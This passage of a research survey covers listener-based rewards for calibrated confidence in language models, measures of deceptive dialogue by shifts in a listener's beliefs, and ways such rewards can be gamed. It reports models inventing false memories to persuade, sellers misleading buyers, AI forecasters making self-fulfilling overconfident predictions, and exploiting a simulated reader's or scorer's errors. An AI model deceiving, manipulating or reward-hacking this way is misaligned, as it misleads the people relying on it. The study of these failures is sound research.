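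They trained Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, in two stages. In the first, Llama wrote several paragraphs on the same topic, and a stronger model summarized them, giving each claim a confidence level based on how often it appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs named one band as the answer and 5% named another, the summary would include both answers with roughly those confidence levels. Training on these summaries taught Llama to express uncertainty.

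The second stage used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a reward. The model wrote a paragraph on the subject of a trivia question, and a reader forecast the answer from the paragraph. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the correct answer. Human readers would have been too slow and expensive, so two other models simulated the reader. One listed the answers the paragraph suggested, and the other assigned them probabilities. When asked which classic book has a boy hiding in a barrel of apples, the trained model gave *Treasure Island* 75%, *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* 15%, *Tom Sawyer* 5% and any other book 5%.

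Band and colleagues compared the resulting model with one rewarded only for correct answers. To measure calibration error, they grouped forecasts by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Human readers took part only in the trivia test.

| Model | Accuracy, human readers | Error, human readers | Error, simulated readers | Error on science exam questions | Error on biomedical questions |
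|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for correct answers | 60% | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| After the first stage | 57% | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| After both stages | 60% | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.34 |

Training greatly improved calibration without reducing accuracy. The benefit extended to human readers, but only partly to unfamiliar subjects. Readers were also told to ignore anything they already knew about the answer, so the test measured what happens when people rely completely on the model rather than how much the model improves a real person's forecasts.

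The definition has the weakness that speaker A illustrates. Band and colleagues point out that a model that always gave its average accuracy as its confidence would have no calibration error, but its confidences would be useless for spotting its mistakes, so they checked that their model used a wide range of confidences. Their reward doesn't share this weakness, since the logarithmic score also rewards resolution. The reward has no explicit baseline and doesn't need one. The reader's score before reading doesn't depend on what the model writes, so subtracting it wouldn't change which text earns the highest reward.

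### Listener-aware training since then

*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) introduced a related method a few weeks later. A simulated listener reads a response with the answer itself removed, and decides whether to accept the answer based on how confident the remaining text sounds. The method ranks accepting a correct answer and rejecting a wrong one as equally good, rejecting a correct answer as worse, and accepting a wrong one as worst. When people judged the trained model's answers to trivia questions, they accepted 47% fewer wrong answers than before its training, and about as many correct ones.

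The model learned to hedge or say "I don't know" when it was likely to be wrong, and to sound authoritative and add details when it was right. This is useful to listeners, but only the final answer is checked for accuracy. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that models often invent supporting stories, such as a memory of seeing a film in the theatre. If a made-up memory helps convince the listener of a correct answer, the model still earns the full reward.

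Later work has changed both the listener and the score:

- *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (2025) trains a model to judge which image people will prefer. Part of the reward depends on the probability that a second model gives to the correct image after reading the first model's reasoning.
- *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) gives the beginning of a model's reasoning to a whole population of listener models, and rewards reasoning that they can follow to the same result.
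- *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) rewrites finished answers so that their hedging matches a calibrated confidence, and uses several language models to judge how confident the new wording sounds.

The reward for image judgements shows why the choice of score still matters. Its listener term is the amount by which the listener's probability for the correct image exceeds 0.5, or zero if the probability is 0.5 or lower. Above 0.5, this is the linear score, so a speaker who is 70% sure of one of two images maximizes its expected score by making the listener certain of that image. The training made the model's judgements more accurate, but the listener term gives the model no reason to convey doubt.

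Researchers can also train a model to be calibrated without simulating a listener. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds a Brier score for the model's stated confidence to a reward for correct answers, and proves that this combination favours accurate and calibrated predictions. Its training improved calibration, while ordinary reinforcement learning harmed it. However, this method doesn't check whether people understand the stated confidence.

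### Measuring deception by what a dialogue leaves behind

The same approach can measure harm. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) defines deception by language models as producing outputs that "systematically induce or maintain false beliefs", without requiring intention. Omissions and misleading true statements both count. Because the definition includes maintaining false beliefs, it covers some cases that Fallis and Lewis would call keeping someone in the dark.

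Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, turned a definition of this kind into a number. In one of their four tasks, a model plays a seller who wants a buyer to come and see a house. The house has a list of features, each of which is either present or absent. Another model plays the buyer, who has no reason to suspect deception, and the researchers estimate the buyer's credence in each feature before and after the conversation. Their measure is

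belief misalignment = (total error after − total error before) / number of the seller's turns

where the error on each feature is the distance between the buyer's credence and the truth. Suppose the buyer starts at 0.5 on five features, and the seller uses four turns to suggest, falsely, that there is a garage. If the buyer's credence in a garage rises to 0.9 and nothing else changes, the misalignment is 0.4 / 4 = 0.1.

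This measure is the accuracy view with the listener's prior as the baseline, so it has the problem with mixed messages that Sobel's test was meant to solve. If the seller also moves the buyer from 0.5 to 0.9 on four features that the house has, the total error falls by 1.2, and the message scores well despite the lie about the garage. The measure also uses the linear score, which does no harm here because the seller knows all the facts, but would encourage a model that was unsure of them to exaggerate.

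To see which measure best matched human judgement, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 20 people to rate how deceptive 60 dialogues were.

| Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | 0.79 |
| How far the listener's beliefs moved, in either direction | 0.74 |
| Share of statements that a judge model called deceptive | 0.67 |
| Share of statements that were false | 0.61 |
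| Judge model's rating of deceptiveness | 0.58 |

Both measures of the listener's beliefs did better than the measures of what the speaker said, which supports the accuracy view. But the second measure doesn't distinguish informing from misleading and did almost as well as the first, so 60 dialogues are too few to show that people respond to the direction of the change.

With ordinary instructions, about 26% of the models' turns were deceptive. Training a model to follow instructions made it more misleading in some tasks and less so in others. With this training, Llama 3.1 8B's score for belief misalignment rose from 0.37 to 0.49 when it was selling a house, but fell from 0.44 to 0.13 when it was giving nutrition advice. A dialogue that informs the listener has a negative raw score, but Abdulhai and colleagues rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. The rescaled scores are therefore better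 for comparing models than for telling whether a listener ended up worse off.

Abdulhai and colleagues then used the measure as a penalty in reinforcement learning. On the house task, misalignment fell from 0.49 for the instruction-trained model to 0.11 for the model trained with the penalty, a reduction of 77.6%. A larger Llama model that was only told to be truthful scored 0.75. They say that the training did not significantly reduce performance, but the average task reward fell from 0.53 to 0.40, perhaps because a seller who doesn't mislead buyers attracts fewer of them.

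Judging the effect of real public messages is harder. *RCMN* (2026) labels influential posts by how they might mislead a reader, not just by whether their claims are factual. It tested five models on 2,216 cases, using a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both misses and false alarms. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 0.63 at recognizing fabricated or altered content but only 0.39 at recognizing posts that weren't misleading, so a reward based on such judgements would often penalize honest messages.

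### Earning the reward without honesty

All these rewards depend on the listener's final forecasts, so a speaker may find dishonest ways to earn them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) similarly argues that rewarding AI systems for true answers need not lead them to say what they believe.

One way to make a listener's forecast accurate is to change the facts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money partly on the basis of the prediction. If the paper announces a probability p, the chance of a run becomes

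p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

They call a prediction honest if it matches what the expert believes will happen once she has made it. The three honest predictions are 10%, 60% and 90%. The next table adds the AI system's expected Brier penalty for each of them and for two dishonest alternatives.

| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance after the announcement | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
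| 3% | 8% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.054 |

The AI system scores best by predicting that a run is certain. That prediction overstates the danger and also causes most of it. Readers who believed the paper would have very accurate forecasts, but their bank would probably fail. Under the logarithmic score, the system would not claim certainty, but it would still score best by announcing a probability of about 97%.

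Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper score favours a dishonest prediction in some situation of this kind, even when only one prediction is honest. For yes-or-no questions, they can design scores that bring the highest-scoring prediction as close to honesty as they like if the forecaster's influence is limited, but they prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also shows that proper scores can reward manipulation, and proposes a class of scores that avoids it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) recommends making forecasters compete for a fixed total reward. So far the argument is theoretical, and Oesterheld and colleagues and Chan support it with proofs and simulations rather than cases of AI systems trained on such scores.

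A speaker can also gain by making events easier to predict. The bank's readers do much better with a forecast of 10% or 90% than with one of 60% because the outcome is less uncertain, although all three forecasts are honest. In Murphy's split, the forecaster is reducing the third term, which a weather forecaster can't change. Suppose an assistant is rewarded for how well its user predicts his own evening, and he is as likely to go out as to stay in. Describing his habits perfectly would leave his penalty at 0.25, but persuading him to stay in could reduce it to zero without any false statements. Oesterheld and colleagues also warn of this incentive, but this too is only an argument.

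Neither problem can arise in the training by Band and colleagues, because nothing a model writes can change which book has the boy in the apple barrel. But the model could learn to exploit the simulated reader's mistakes. If the simulated reader takes "possible" to mean 51%, as the models in the study by Petridis and colleagues did on average, a speaker with a credence of 51% would earn the best reward for using that word. An average human reader would take it to mean 37%, which would add 0.02 to that reader's expected Brier penalty.

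*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) reports this kind of drift in a different task, where a model is rewarded for its AI research proposals according to how well a learned scorer predicts they will turn out. When the scorer stayed the same throughout training, the gap between predicted and real rewards rose sharply after 64 steps and reached about 2.0 at step 96. When the researchers kept updating the scorer with real results, the gap was 0.85 at step 96 and later fell to 0.17. The original scorer could no longer rank proposals from the model trained with the updated scorer, and picked the better of two only 46% of the time, which is below chance.

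The evidence on simulated readers is more encouraging but limited. Band and colleagues added a penalty that kept their model from drifting too far from its first-stage writing, and its calibration error was almost the same with human readers as with simulated ones. But as they acknowledge, many of its confidence statements were percentages, which are hard to misread. The LACIE model, which relies more on tone and detail, also helped human listeners. Abdulhai and colleagues tested their seller with a simulated buyer, using the same measure they had trained it on, so their result can't show how much of the improvement would carry over to human buyers.
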